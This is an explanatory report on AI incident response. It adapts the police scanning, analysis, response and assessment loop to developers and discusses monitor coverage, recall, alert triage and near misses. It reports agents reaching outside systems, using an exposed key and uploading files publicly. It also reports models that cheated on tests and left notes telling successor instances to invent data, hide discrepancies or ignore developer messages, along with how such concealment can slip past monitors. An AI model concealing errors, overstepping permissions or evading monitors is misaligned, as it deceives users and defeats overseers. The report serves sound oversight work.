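# How AI developers respond to incidents and judge whether their fixes worked

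## Incidents, recurring problems and the four-step loop

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something nobody authorised. The system may be a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, or an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps with little supervision. Agents have made the subject pressing. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects cases from 2026 in which agents being trained or tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) reached the real computer systems of outside organisations. In one case, an Anthropic model published a malicious software package, and 15 machines installed it.

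After an incident, the developer (the company that built the AI system) has to work out what happened, stop the harm, make a change to prevent a repeat, and check whether the change worked. In the 1980s, researchers and police officers in Virginia devised a four-step loop for dealing with recurring problems: scanning, analysis, response and assessment. The loop only partly suits AI developers.

### Six terms and one example

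Suppose a company sells an office assistant, an agent that can read, move and delete files on a firm's shared drive. A user asks it to free up space, and it deletes a folder of signed contracts that it didn't have permission to touch.

This was an incident, meaning a single event in which an AI system caused harm or departed from what it was authorised to do. It meets both conditions, though either would be enough. If the folder had held only duplicates, the assistant would still have exceeded its permission. The firm would have lost its contracts even if the user had given the assistant full permission over the whole drive.

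On another day the assistant proposes the same deletion, but the user reads the confirmation box and clicks "cancel". This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The assistant crossed no limit, because it asked before it acted. A harmless act that does cross a limit counts as an incident. Near misses are worth recording because they can reveal the same cause as the real losses, without anyone being harmed.

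Over two months the company receives thirty reports of lost files, most of them from users whose drives were nearly full. These reports now form a problem, which is a group of similar incidents that recur and plausibly share a cause or a setting. Because the link need only be plausible, the company can start tracking the problem before it knows why the assistant behaves this way. A developer's problem set consists of the problems it has defined and is tracking. It is harder to decide how similar incidents must be to belong to the same problem, especially when each release behaves differently.

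A release puts into use a new or updated model, or a change to its instructions, tools or safeguards. A company that rewrites the standing instructions the assistant receives at the start of every session has made a release, even if the underlying model is the same. The definition is broad because any of these changes can alter what the assistant does when a drive is full.

When the reports pile up, the company switches off the delete command for every customer. This is containment, a fast measure that stops the present harm without removing its cause. Files stop vanishing, but the model hasn't changed, and customers can no longer use the command to free up space. Some weeks later the company rebuilds the tool so that deletions outside the permitted folder fail, trains the model to stop and ask when it runs out of permitted files, and turns the command back on. That is a fix, a lasting change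 meant to stop a problem from recurring. The term describes the change's purpose, so a fix that fails is still a fix. The company can announce a fix on the day it ships but can only find out later whether it worked.

Other writers make these distinctions differently, so their totals may not be directly comparable. Lemieux and Abouzeid count each documented departure from a specified norm, by one agent or a coordinated set of agents, as one incident, and they name whose norm it was. The departure need not cause harm, and repeating it within an incident does not add to the count. They also describe tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A register could count these as 19 incidents, 10 or one, depending on its unit.

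### Ordinary incident response

Most of what organisations know about handling such events comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard American guidance, currently SP 800-61 revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It uses the definition of an incident from US federal law: an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, information or an information system, or that violates or threatens to violate laws, security policies or rules of acceptable use. Because this definition includes threats, a security team following it would log some near misses as incidents.

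The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons fed the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that NIST dropped this model because incidents used to be fairly rare and narrow in scope, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so organisations that wait until the end to learn lessons learn them too late. The new model has six functions. Govern, identify and protect cover the ongoing work of managing risk, while detect, respond and recover cover the handling of the incident itself. Lessons from all six feed into continuous improvement at any time.

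Monitoring tools typically turn up many odd events, and software filters them down to a number people can read. Analysts declare an incident when an event meets criteria the organisation set beforehand. Handlers then limit the damage, look for the root cause and restore operations. They take incidents in order of risk, as Nelson and colleagues advise, rather than in order of arrival. Leaders may have to approve drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. Near the end, particularly after a major incident, everyone involved may meet to go over what happened, what they did and how well it worked.

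This is a good procedure for the deleted contracts. The team would switch off the delete command, recover the folder from a backup and write up the lessons. But a team can do all of this well for thirty incidents without fixing the problem that caused them all. Nelson and colleagues do want organisations to prevent recurrence, and they list the options for any risk: accept it, reduce it, share it with another party or avoid it. However, the procedure handles one incident at a time, so an organisation has to make a separate effort to notice that several are related.

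IT service management, the discipline of running computer services for an organisation, makes that effort a separate job. In ITIL, a widely used body of guidance, incident management means getting the service running again as quickly as possible, while problem management means finding and removing the cause of one or more incidents. The jobs are separate because they conflict. Restarting a crashed server brings the service back in a minute but may also wipe out the evidence of why it crashed. If the same people do both jobs under the same deadline, they usually put restoring the service first.

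ITIL uses "problem" to mean the cause of incidents, while police researchers use it to mean the trouble people experience, with the cause still to be found. The police usage is more convenient for AI, because a developer may go a long time without knowing why a model does something and still need a name for what it is trying to reduce.

### From single calls to problems: Goldstein's argument

Herman Goldstein, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, set out the police version in *Improving Policing* (1979). The paper opens with a newspaper story about an English bus service whose drivers sped past queues of waiting passengers. The company's defence was that drivers could not keep to the timetable if they stopped to pick people up. Goldstein thought police forces had the same habit, which he called the "means over ends" syndrome. They had spent decades improving their staffing, equipment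 and speed of response, and had given far less attention to what happened to the problems people called about.

Goldstein's best example is a sixteen-week experiment in which officers disguised themselves as easy victims to catch street robbers. The speaker who described it to a conference of police administrators was pleased that the disguises had intrigued the public and that the unit's morale had risen. The unit arrested 216 people for robbery, but its members estimated that more than half of them would not have committed a robbery if the decoy had not tempted them. Goldstein concluded that the project had added over 100 robberies to the city's total, even though the arrest count made it look successful. A developer that reports how many bad actions its filters blocked could make the same mistake, because the number can rise when the filters improve and also when the model behaves worse.

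Goldstein proposed that police make problems their unit of work, meaning the whole range of troublesome situations that bring people to them, from burglaries and runaway children to noise and fear. For each problem, a force should find out what it already knows, what it does at present, what else it could do, and how it would judge whether a new response was better. Many of these problems reach the police because nobody else has solved them, so he thought it more realistic to aim at reducing their volume, preventing repetition and easing the suffering they cause than at eliminating them.

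Much of the article is about defining problems narrowly, and this is the part most relevant to AI. Goldstein argued that legal labels hide different kinds of behaviour. "Arson" covers vandalism by teenagers, fires set by people with severe psychological problems, criminals destroying evidence, owners seeking insurance money and gangs using fire to intimidate. Each calls for a different response. He wanted descriptions as narrow as teenagers snatching the purses of elderly women who wait for buses downtown in the early hours of darkness. Similar problems might be merged later, but nobody could be sure they were similar before analysing them.

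Goldstein also showed the harm that defining a problem too loosely can do. New York City trained its officers to mediate in domestic disturbances instead of making arrests, and the programme had clear public support. According to Goldstein, the department did not sufficiently separate ordinary quarrels from cases in which a husband was repeatedly beating his wife. The abuse cases led to a lawsuit, and the settlement barred officers from mediating where there had been a felony. The affair also weakened support for mediation in the milder cases, where Goldstein still thought it the more intelligent response.

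### Newport News and the four steps

The four-step loop took its form in a test in Newport News, Virginia, a city of about 155,000 people with a police department of 280 employees. *Problem-Solving* (Eck and Spelman, 1987) describes the project, which the department ran with the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police chiefs. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, funded it and set the conditions. Officers of every rank had to be able to use the system in their daily work, with no special unit or extra resources, and any large force had to be able to copy it.

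Eck and Spelman argued that underlying conditions (the people involved, the physical place, the way the public deals with the situation) create a problem, and that incidents are its symptoms. They compared answering each call as it comes to taking aspirin, which brings real relief from a complaint that is likely to return. Goldstein had stressed that incidents with the same label can have different causes. Eck and Spelman added that incidents with different labels can share a cause, as when a run-down apartment complex gives rise to burglary, vandalism and the harassment of passers-by. Narrower categories protect against grouping unrelated incidents together, but not against separating related ones.

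A task force of twelve department members designed the four-stage process, later known as SARA after the stages' initials. The table compares what the officers did with what the company in the running example would ask.

| Step | In Newport News | For the vanishing files |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | An officer identifies an issue and decides whether it is really a problem | Do the thirty reports belong together, and how many cases did nobody report? |
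| Analysis | Officers collect information inside and outside the department on the problem's scope, nature and causes | Which releases, requests and drive conditions do the deletions have in common? |
| Response | Officers develop and carry out solutions, with help from other agencies and anyone else who can contribute | What change would remove the condition, and who is in a position to make it? |
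| Assessment | Officers evaluate how effective the response was | Did deletions fall for each thousand clean-up requests, and was the change the reason? |

The official summary of the project, the Office of Justice Programs' *Newport News Tests Problem-Oriented Policing*, describes the first step, scanning, as looking over individual events to group related ones and define a problem. Eck and Spelman regarded analysis as the most important step, and the task force wrote a checklist for it. It covered the people involved (victims, offenders and third parties), the events and what came before and after them, and what citizens and institutions were already doing about the problem. The last of these is easy to forget. In the office-assistant example, it would lead an investigator to the customer's own administrator, who may have been restoring lost folders from backup for weeks without telling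 the company.

The process is a loop because officers can use the results of an assessment to revise the response, collect more data or redefine the problem. In the example of the assistant, the company might assess its fix after some weeks. If files are still vanishing, but only for customers who use the desktop version, the company may find that the rebuilt tool never reached that version. In that case its analysis was sound and it needs to finish the response. If reports have dropped but far fewer people are using the clean-up feature, the company cannot yet tell whether the fix worked, and it needs data on use. If contracts no longer disappear but users begin to complain that the assistant overwrites old files with empty ones, then "deletes files outside its area" was probably the wrong description of the problem. A better one might be "forces its way through when it cannot finish a task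 within its limits", and the company has to sort its incident reports again.

In a 2004 report, the US National Research Council stressed the same distinction for police, saying that after a failure they should ask whether they had the wrong idea or carried out a good one badly. Without an assessment, the two look the same from outside, and an organisation may drop a sound idea or repeat a bad one with more effort.

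By June 1986 the department was working on about two dozen problems, three of which were far enough along to evaluate. Burglaries in the New Briarfield apartment complex had fallen by 35 percent, robberies in the central business district by 40 percent, and thefts from vehicles parked outside the Newport News shipyard by 55 percent. These results were encouraging, but three problems are a small sample, and the others might not turn out as well. The Forum's staff had also helped develop the approach they were evaluating. The National Institute of Justice called the approach promising, said that its full potential still had to be assessed, and announced tests in three more cities.

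### How well the loop works in policing

Much more evidence has built up since. Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues (2020) reviewed it in *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They pooled 34 studies, of which 28 were American, five British and one Canadian. Nine were randomised experiments, and the other 25 compared places or groups without random assignment. On average, crime and disorder fell by 33.8 percent in the areas and groups that received problem-oriented policing, relative to those that received ordinary policing. The results favoured problem-oriented policing in 31 of the 34 studies. The reviewers found no significant evidence that crime had moved elsewhere (displacement).

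Their measure would work equally well for counts of AI incidents. Let *a* and *b* be the number of crimes in the treated area before and after the intervention, and *c* and *d* the numbers in the comparison area. The relative incidence rate ratio is (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*). If burglaries in the treated area drop from 300 to 200 while the comparison area stays at 300, the ratio is (300 × 300) / (200 × 300), or 1.5. The treated area then has a third fewer burglaries than it would have had if it had followed the comparison area's trend. If the comparison area also drops from 300 to 200, the ratio is 1, which indicates that the intervention had no effect. A simple before-and-after count would show the same one-third fall in both cases.

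The average is less reliable than it looks. The effect was smaller in the randomised experiments, and smaller again after the reviewers corrected for journals' tendency to publish successes. The reviewers also accepted studies that compared a target area with the rest of the city, which was reasonable because police choose places for particular reasons and a close match is hard to find. But police usually choose a place because its numbers are bad, and unusually bad numbers tend to improve somewhat whatever anyone does. The effects also varied widely between studies, as one would expect, since Weisburd, Hinkle and Telep (2019) observed in *Updated protocol* that problem-oriented policing is better thought of as a process than as a specific intervention. An average that combines a crackdown on drug corners with a change in how builders store kitchen appliances is a poor guide to what the next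 project will achieve.

The cause of an improvement can also be unclear. In one randomised trial in Jersey City, police applied problem-solving to 12 violent crime hot spots, and only those places received concentrated police attention. Hinkle and colleagues point out that the design cannot separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of concentrating officers in a place. An earlier Jersey City experiment on drug markets reduced this problem by assigning a similar number of detectives to both groups. One group worked from an analysis of each location, while the other made arrests in the usual way. The same doubt would apply to a developer that put its ten best engineers on a problem, followed the four steps and saw the numbers improve.

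Police practice has also been much weaker than the theory. Hinkle and colleagues report that forces often carry out only parts of the four steps, which researchers call "shallow" problem-solving. Goldstein (2003) complained that people had used his term for a wide variety of initiatives, many of them only loosely related to the original concept. He later said that he had given too little weight to the need for people with research and assessment skills. For an earlier period in England and Wales, *Problem Oriented Policing Brit POP* reports mixed success everywhere and no initiative with a formal way of assessing its outcomes. Decades later, Ashby, Clemmow and colleagues drew on the experience of 86 people familiar with the approach and concluded that police there still did not use it habitually.

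The search for the Campbell review gives a rough idea of how rare good assessment is. The review screened the full text of 983 documents, 746 of them entries for two awards for problem-oriented projects, so most described work that a police force was proud of. Only 39 met the criteria, mainly a comparison group and something like the four steps. Some of the rest will have failed for reasons other than lacking a comparison group, but most forces that believed they had solved a problem had probably not set up a comparison that could show it.

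The average effect of about a third comes from programmes that only roughly followed the steps, so a thorough version might do better. In a companion article, Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues reported preliminary signs of larger effects where the response was broader and involved more partner organisations, and where more of the police agency took part. But for forty years trained professionals have found the method hard to sustain, so it is likely to be hard to sustain elsewhere. They neglect analysis and assessment, the steps that distinguish it from ordinary incident response.

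### Carrying the loop over to AI

No AI developer appears to use the four-step loop by name. Analysts choose to apply it to a company's work, and it helps them notice what a public account leaves out. A company may still have done an assessment even if its report has no heading for one.

The borrowing has precedents. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) argued in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* that security researchers should adopt the crime-prevention frameworks that criminologists had built around physical places. Ife and colleagues found that they first had to work out what a "place" is online. Galinkin (2022) proposed in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* bringing incident response from information security into AI development. Lemieux and Abouzeid have since compared criminological theories with the 2026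 incidents, but claim only that the comparison is plausible and useful.

Nor is there a settled rival that the loop would have to displace. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security needed most. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI incidents came third on the list of the most cost-effective things to develop, which suggests that the participants did not think the existing ones adequate. (Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, as they disclose.)

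The strongest reason to expect the loop to work better for AI than it has for the police is that a developer can run an incident again. If the company has a full record of the session in which the contracts disappeared, including the user's request, the contents of the drive and the assistant's instructions and tools, it can restore that situation and run the assistant through it a thousand times. Language models normally choose their words partly by chance, so the result is a rate, say 40 deletions in 1,000 runs. The company can then change one thing, such as the wording of the instructions, and run another thousand. Police cannot repeat a Friday night with the same teenagers and better street lighting. In principle, developers can therefore make the comparison that most police projects never had, and do so inexpensively. However, the replay is only as good as the record, and a model may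 behave differently if it recognises a test.

A developer can also see more than a police department can. Goldstein warned that a chief is a poor source on how officers actually respond to a given call, and that officers are reluctant to speak candidly, so researchers have to ride along for long periods to find out. An AI company that keeps logs has something close to a ride-along in every session, provided it is allowed to read them and does. The developer of the office assistant also owns the delete tool and can alter the model itself, whereas Newport News needed other agencies and private owners to change the conditions behind a problem. But the developer does not own the customer's drive or the outside systems that an agent may reach, so it too will sometimes need partners.

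However, developers often replace their models every few months. The Newport News project was under way by September 1984, and 21 months later only three problems had reached the point where anyone could judge the result. That delay was tolerable because conditions at the apartment complex and the shipyard car parks were much the same when the assessors came back to count. A developer that took 21 months over the vanishing files might replace the assistant's model several times in that period. If deletions then fell, the cause might be the fix, or the newer model might be less likely to delete things. Even if the fix worked, the next model could bring the behaviour back for a different reason, and the company could wrongly conclude that the fix had never worked.

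Replay partly solves this, because a developer can keep a retired model and run it beside its successor on the same recorded cases, with and without the fix. The developer cannot hold users constant in the same way, because their requests change as the product does. Some fixes also survive a change of model better than others. A tool that blocks deletions outside the permitted folder does so whichever model calls it, but a model trained to ask before deleting may be replaced by one that does not ask. A developer that expects to replace its models often therefore has some reason to put fixes into tools and permissions where it can, and to describe problems by the setting in which they occur.

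A one-third reduction in burglary is a good result for police in a neighbourhood, but the same reduction would not count as a fix for the office assistant. About twenty customers would lose their files in the next two months, instead of thirty. A developer can sometimes eliminate a problem, as when the company permanently removes the delete command, but users then lose the feature. Where the behaviour comes from the model's own judgement, Goldstein's more modest aims of fewer incidents and less harm are probably the right ones, and the developer should say in advance how much of a reduction it would accept.

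The most serious limit is that the loop needs repetition. Officers found problems by noticing that calls resembled one another, and the assessors judged a response by counting later calls. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network once, its developer has no series of incidents to count and would not want to wait for a second before starting the analysis. The developer has to begin from the single event. It can look for similar near misses and replay the recorded session many times in a closed test environment, which provides the repetition it needs for measurement without another real break-in.

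## Scanning for incidents and early signs

A developer has to find out that incidents happened before it can group them into problems. Police in Newport News began with calls that citizens had already made. An AI developer gets complaints too, but an agent can do something wrong midway through a three-hour task and still give the user a result that looks fine. Developers therefore combine automatic monitors with reports from their own staff and from outsiders.

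### What automatic monitors see

AI providers monitor in layers, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The fastest layer consists of filters and real-time classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspect. They screen requests and answers and can block a bad one before it does damage. Because the user is waiting, they have to decide quickly, usually from a short stretch of text.

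That works better for a request for a bomb recipe than for the office assistant. The classifier receives a command to delete a folder, but whether the command is wrong depends on what the user asked for twenty steps earlier and on whose folder it is. OpenAI has made the same point about its own systems, saying that many safety controls judge one action at a time and that models working alone for hours or days strain that approach.

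Flagged activity then goes to slower classifiers, which have more computing power and time. They can read the whole session and discard false alarms, which makes the remaining alerts more trustworthy. But they examine only what the fast classifier flagged, so they can't catch incidents it missed. If the fast classifier flags 70 percent of the real incidents and the slower classifiers uphold 80 percent of those, together they find 56 percent.

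Periodic review of stored logs doesn't have this weakness, because the reviewers can search everything the company kept. They can also compare sessions, so they can see that similar folder deletions at forty firms suggest a fault, even if each one looks like an ordinary clean-up. And they can search for behaviour that nobody had thought of when the classifiers were trained. The drawback is that the harm has usually happened by the time anyone looks. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan of its logs for break-ins by its models missed one of four.

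A developer can review only the records it holds. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes who receives data about a model's use. A company that builds an application on another company's model receives its users' data. So does the company that hosts the model, though users and application builders often expect the host to leave that data private. The host need not be the developer. Microsoft, for example, hosts a model built by the French company Mistral. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can run it on their own machines, and the developer can't see how they use it.

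### What people notice

Employees use their company's models every day and read the output of training runs, so they come across odd behaviour that no classifier was designed to detect. But they see only a small part of the activity, and an engineer who dismisses a strange result leaves no record of it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets up a formal way to report such observations. Any employee can flag a possible case for the safety and alignment teams to investigate, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

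Users know things that a log doesn't contain, such as whether they wanted the folder. They often miss faults that produce plausible results, such as an invented figure in a spreadsheet. They also can't report harm done to people who have never used the product.

People whose systems an agent enters sometimes discover the incident themselves. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Outside researchers who test models also help, because they try things the developer didn't think of. But they usually have far less access to logs, and often can't tell whether a problem is isolated or recurring.

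Public databases can help a developer learn about a competitor's failure before encountering the same failure itself. Sidhu and colleagues describe the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which searches reputable news media. These databases contain only incidents that somebody made public, so they are likely to over-represent newsworthy cases. They also rarely include the number of sessions needed to calculate an incident rate.

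The best available figure for how much developers depend on people to report incidents comes from Microsoft. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed the company's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors reported the rest. The gap arose partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, against 74 in the other services.

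Most of these incidents were service failures, so the figure is only a rough guide to misbehaviour by models. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied closely, 49.8 percent involved slow or degraded service, 35.7 percent involved failed deployments, and only 14.5 percent were cases where the service ran normally but returned bad output. A monitor that tracks error rates and response times will detect a failing server but record a fluent wrong answer as a success, and users often had to report those cases. The human share for misbehaviour may therefore be higher than 38.3 percent. But the data ends before agents were in wide use, and developers have since built monitors specifically for them.

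### Coverage and recall

The Microsoft percentages describe incidents that somebody found. If neither a monitor nor a person noticed an incident, it appears nowhere in the calculation.

How much a monitor finds depends on two quantities. Coverage is the share of model activity that any monitor examines. Recall is the share of real incidents in the examined activity that the monitor flags. When incidents are equally likely in examined and unexamined activity, the expected number detected is

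detected incidents = real incidents × coverage × recall

Suppose the company behind the office assistant improves its monitoring over three months, and the assistant itself improves in the third.

| Month | Real deletions | Coverage | Recall | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 20% | 60% | 12 |
| February | 100 | 80% | 60% | 48 |
| March | 50 | 80% | 90% | 36 |

From January to March, the real number of deletions halved while the detected number tripled. Anyone who sees only the detected number will think that the assistant got worse. The opposite error can also occur, because a company that cuts its monitoring budget will see its incident count fall even if its assistant has not improved.

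Coverage and recall also affect how long a developer takes to notice a problem. With January's values, each deletion has a 12 percent chance of detection (0.2 × 0.6). If detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *n* deletions is 1 − 0.88ⁿ, or about 47 percent after five deletions and 90 percent after eighteen. If the assistant wrongly deletes a folder once a day, the developer will probably know within a couple of weeks, but if it does so once a month, the behaviour could easily go unnoticed for most of a year.

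The formula overstates the chance of detection when coverage is uneven. A company might examine 20 percent of all sessions but none from customers who have opted out of logging. If the deletions happen mainly in those customers' sessions, the true chance of detection is close to zero.

A developer can work out its coverage by counting. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on incidents the monitor missed. The developer can feed the monitor sessions that contain known incidents and see how many it flags, but this tests only the kinds of incident the developer already knows about. The developer can also have people read a random sample of unflagged sessions. With 100 deletions in 100,000 sessions, full coverage and 60 percent recall, the monitor misses 40 deletions, and someone would have to read about 2,500 unflagged sessions on average to find one of them. It takes less work to check,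 for each incident that a user or employee reported, whether a monitor examined that session and, if so, why it raised no alarm.

### Notes that told a model to hide its mistakes

One of the six cases that OpenAI published with its framework was hard for several of these channels to catch. When a model's record of a long task grows too big, the system condenses it into a summary, and a fresh instance of the model continues from there. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some instances used these summaries to tell their successors to conceal things from the user. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an agent that couldn't find some historical data and proposed inventing plausible values and admitting it only if the user asked. It also describes an agent that noticed its sources didn't match their labels and told its successor not to mention the discrepancy.

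The evidence was in the intermediate summaries, so somebody had to be monitoring those to find it. A person who saw only the finished work would have had little reason to complain, and a classifier that read only the final answer would have flagged nothing.

OpenAI found the notes on 9 July 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, so at least two weeks had probably passed since the training in which the notes appeared. METR had already listed cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the model's tendencies, based partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI therefore knew that the model sometimes hid its misbehaviour before discovering that it used notes to do so.

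Mediafax also reports that the behaviour appeared in 2.15 percent of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 percent of those from the training of the later GPT-6 Astra. The behaviour became about eight times rarer only if the monitor recognised the notes about equally well in both models. If Astra worded them less openly, the monitor would have missed more of them, which would also have lowered the percentage. OpenAI cautions against taking its reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave.

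METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught cheating and concealment, reasoning that it would also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking. The inference is fairly strong for behaviour that is just as visible, and METR stressed that the model misbehaved quite openly. It is weaker for a model that is better at hiding, because catching clumsy concealment is little evidence that the monitoring would catch skilful concealment. METR seems to accept this. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* quotes METR as saying that a model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, since the model might have learned to evade detection.

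In a related case, an unreleased model of the Astra family wrote instructions unrelated to its task into its summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. According to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026), a monitor raised an alert, and researchers then built a detector for that behaviour and used it to scan the training data, where they found 27 such summaries. The company discovered the 18 July incident on 9 August, about three weeks later.

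OpenAI's delays in discovering its other cases varied widely. On 15 May 2026, a model looking for revenue figures used an access key that someone had left exposed in public code, and OpenAI discovered this ten days later. Another model uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it would have a web page to cite. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates that episode to October 2025, and Financial Express dates its discovery to 25 May 2026, about seven months later. OpenAI discovered both cases on the same day, which suggests that somebody found them together in a search of old records.

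### Deciding which alerts matter

Once a report comes in, someone has to triage it, which means judging how urgent it is and sending it to the right people. Most organisations use a short scale of severity levels so that they don't have to argue each case from scratch. Level 3 on OpenAI's scale for misaligned behaviour covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to, such as some data deletions.

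An incident can be rated severe even if it does no damage. In another of OpenAI's six cases, agents building a spreadsheet together couldn't open one another's files, so they put the workbook on a public file-sharing service. According to Mediafax, the company's expanded monitoring treats this kind of event as P0, its highest priority. The reports don't mention any harm from the upload, but the agents had moved working files onto the public internet without permission, and a similar upload could expose sensitive data such as medical records.

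The level determines who hears about a problem. For the office assistant, a clumsy file name can wait in the product team's queue. A deleted folder should reach the engineer on call and the team that owns the delete tool. Repeated deletions at several firms should also reach, at any hour, someone with the authority to switch off the delete command for every customer.

Chen and colleagues found that 14.3 percent of the AI incidents that people reported went to the wrong team first and had to be transferred, against 9.3 percent of those that monitors raised. A monitor's ticket usually names the failing service and may link to a guide for fixing it, whereas a customer who writes "my contracts are gone" can't tell whether the model, the delete tool or the firm's own backup software caused the loss. Chen and colleagues think these transfers are one reason AI incidents took about 70 percent longer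 to mitigate than incidents in other services.

Weak signals, meaning reports that probably have an innocent explanation, are harder to decide on. A developer can compare the cost of checking with the loss it would prevent. If an hour of an engineer's time costs $100 and an undetected fault would cost customers $50,000, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 0.2 percent. Most people would instinctively wait until a fault seemed much more likely than that, so the developer should decide in advance which signs go straight to a senior person, however weak the evidence. These should include attempts to evade a monitor, contact with outside systems, and unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI mentions such communication first among the actions its models took in the July 2026 incident, which ended with them inside other companies' systems.

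Monitoring can also fail by raising too many alerts. Chen and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an incident when more than 4 percent of a service's calls fail within an hour. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false ones. Even at the thresholds Microsoft was using, 11.0 percent of monitors' alarms in AI services were false, compared with 3.8 percent in other services.

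When the behaviour is rare, a far higher proportion of alerts can be false. In the example of 100,000 sessions with 100 wrongful deletions, suppose the monitor flags 60 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags just 1 percent of the rest. The reviewers get 60 real alerts and 999 false ones. After a week in which about 17 of every 18 alerts were false, they will start closing them without reading to the end, which is known as alert fatigue. If they wrongly close half of the real alerts, the company finds only 30 of the 100 deletions. A stricter monitor that flagged only 45 real cases and a handful of false ones would have done better, because the reviewers would have read every alert. Sidhu and colleagues expect this balance to become more difficult as AI systems and their monitors grow.

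Developers can reduce the number of alerts to review by merging duplicates and setting a low alert threshold only for the most dangerous behaviours. Police dispatchers do something similar when they send a car to every report of a gun but not to every report of noise.

Deciding how soon to publish a case is separate from deciding how dangerous it is. Under OpenAI's framework, investigators assign each case to one of three publication tracks. Gulf News reports a target of six business days for publishing cases that need little further work and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the July 2026 incident would have gone into that last group. Complex cases take longer to understand, but this means the cases outsiders most need to hear about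 can wait the longest, unless a legal reporting deadline applies.

### Near misses

Near misses are worth recording mainly because they outnumber losses. If twenty users click "cancel" for each one who loses a folder, a company that counts cancellations can see the pattern weeks earlier than it could from lost folders alone. It also learns how often the user's attention was the only protection, which the losses don't reveal. If a designer later makes the confirmation box easier to dismiss, the company can estimate how many near misses will turn into losses.

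Established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses to detect hazards. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and the definitions in use are one obstacle. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it led to harm, and the European Union's AI Act takes the same approach to the "serious incidents" that companies must report. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, includes near harm. California's law on advanced AI covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. A company that designs its incident register to satisfy the European rules may have nowhere to record a near miss such as a cancelled deletion.

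Near misses are also easy to overlook because nobody complains about them. The software may log a click on "cancel" as a normal event, without the reason. Recording near misses also adds to the alerts that reviewers already struggle to read, and a written list of known hazards could embarrass the company in court if one of them later hurt somebody. Stein and colleagues note that AI companies have limited incentives to share monitoring information publicly, and some of the same pressures probably discourage them from writing it down.

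Events that did cross a line can be missed in the same way if they don't fit a category. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site that spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. According to The Business Times, OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. That may be a fair reason not to issue another announcement, but when scanning for incidents, the developer needs to count every repeat, even if it publishes only the first, because recurrence turns separate incidents into a problem.

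The record can be short. For a near miss, it should give the release, what the model was trying to do, and what stopped it. A deletion that a permission check blocked is much less worrying than one that failed because the user happened to be watching.

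## Deciding which incidents are one problem when every release behaves differently

Once a developer has collected its incidents and near misses, it has to decide which of them belong together. The rest of the loop depends on this grouping, because the team looks for a cause that the incidents in a group share and later judges its fix by whether the group stops growing. If the company behind the office assistant groups its thirty lost folders with four corrupted spreadsheets, the team may spend weeks looking for a shared cause that doesn't exist.

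### The police test for a problem

Police analysts have a written test for deciding which incidents are one problem. Step 14 of Clarke and Eck's *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps*, a manual published by the US Department of Justice, gives six criteria under the acronym CHEERS: community, harm, expectation, events, recurrence and similarity. A candidate problem that lacks any of the six is probably unsuitable for a problem-solving project.

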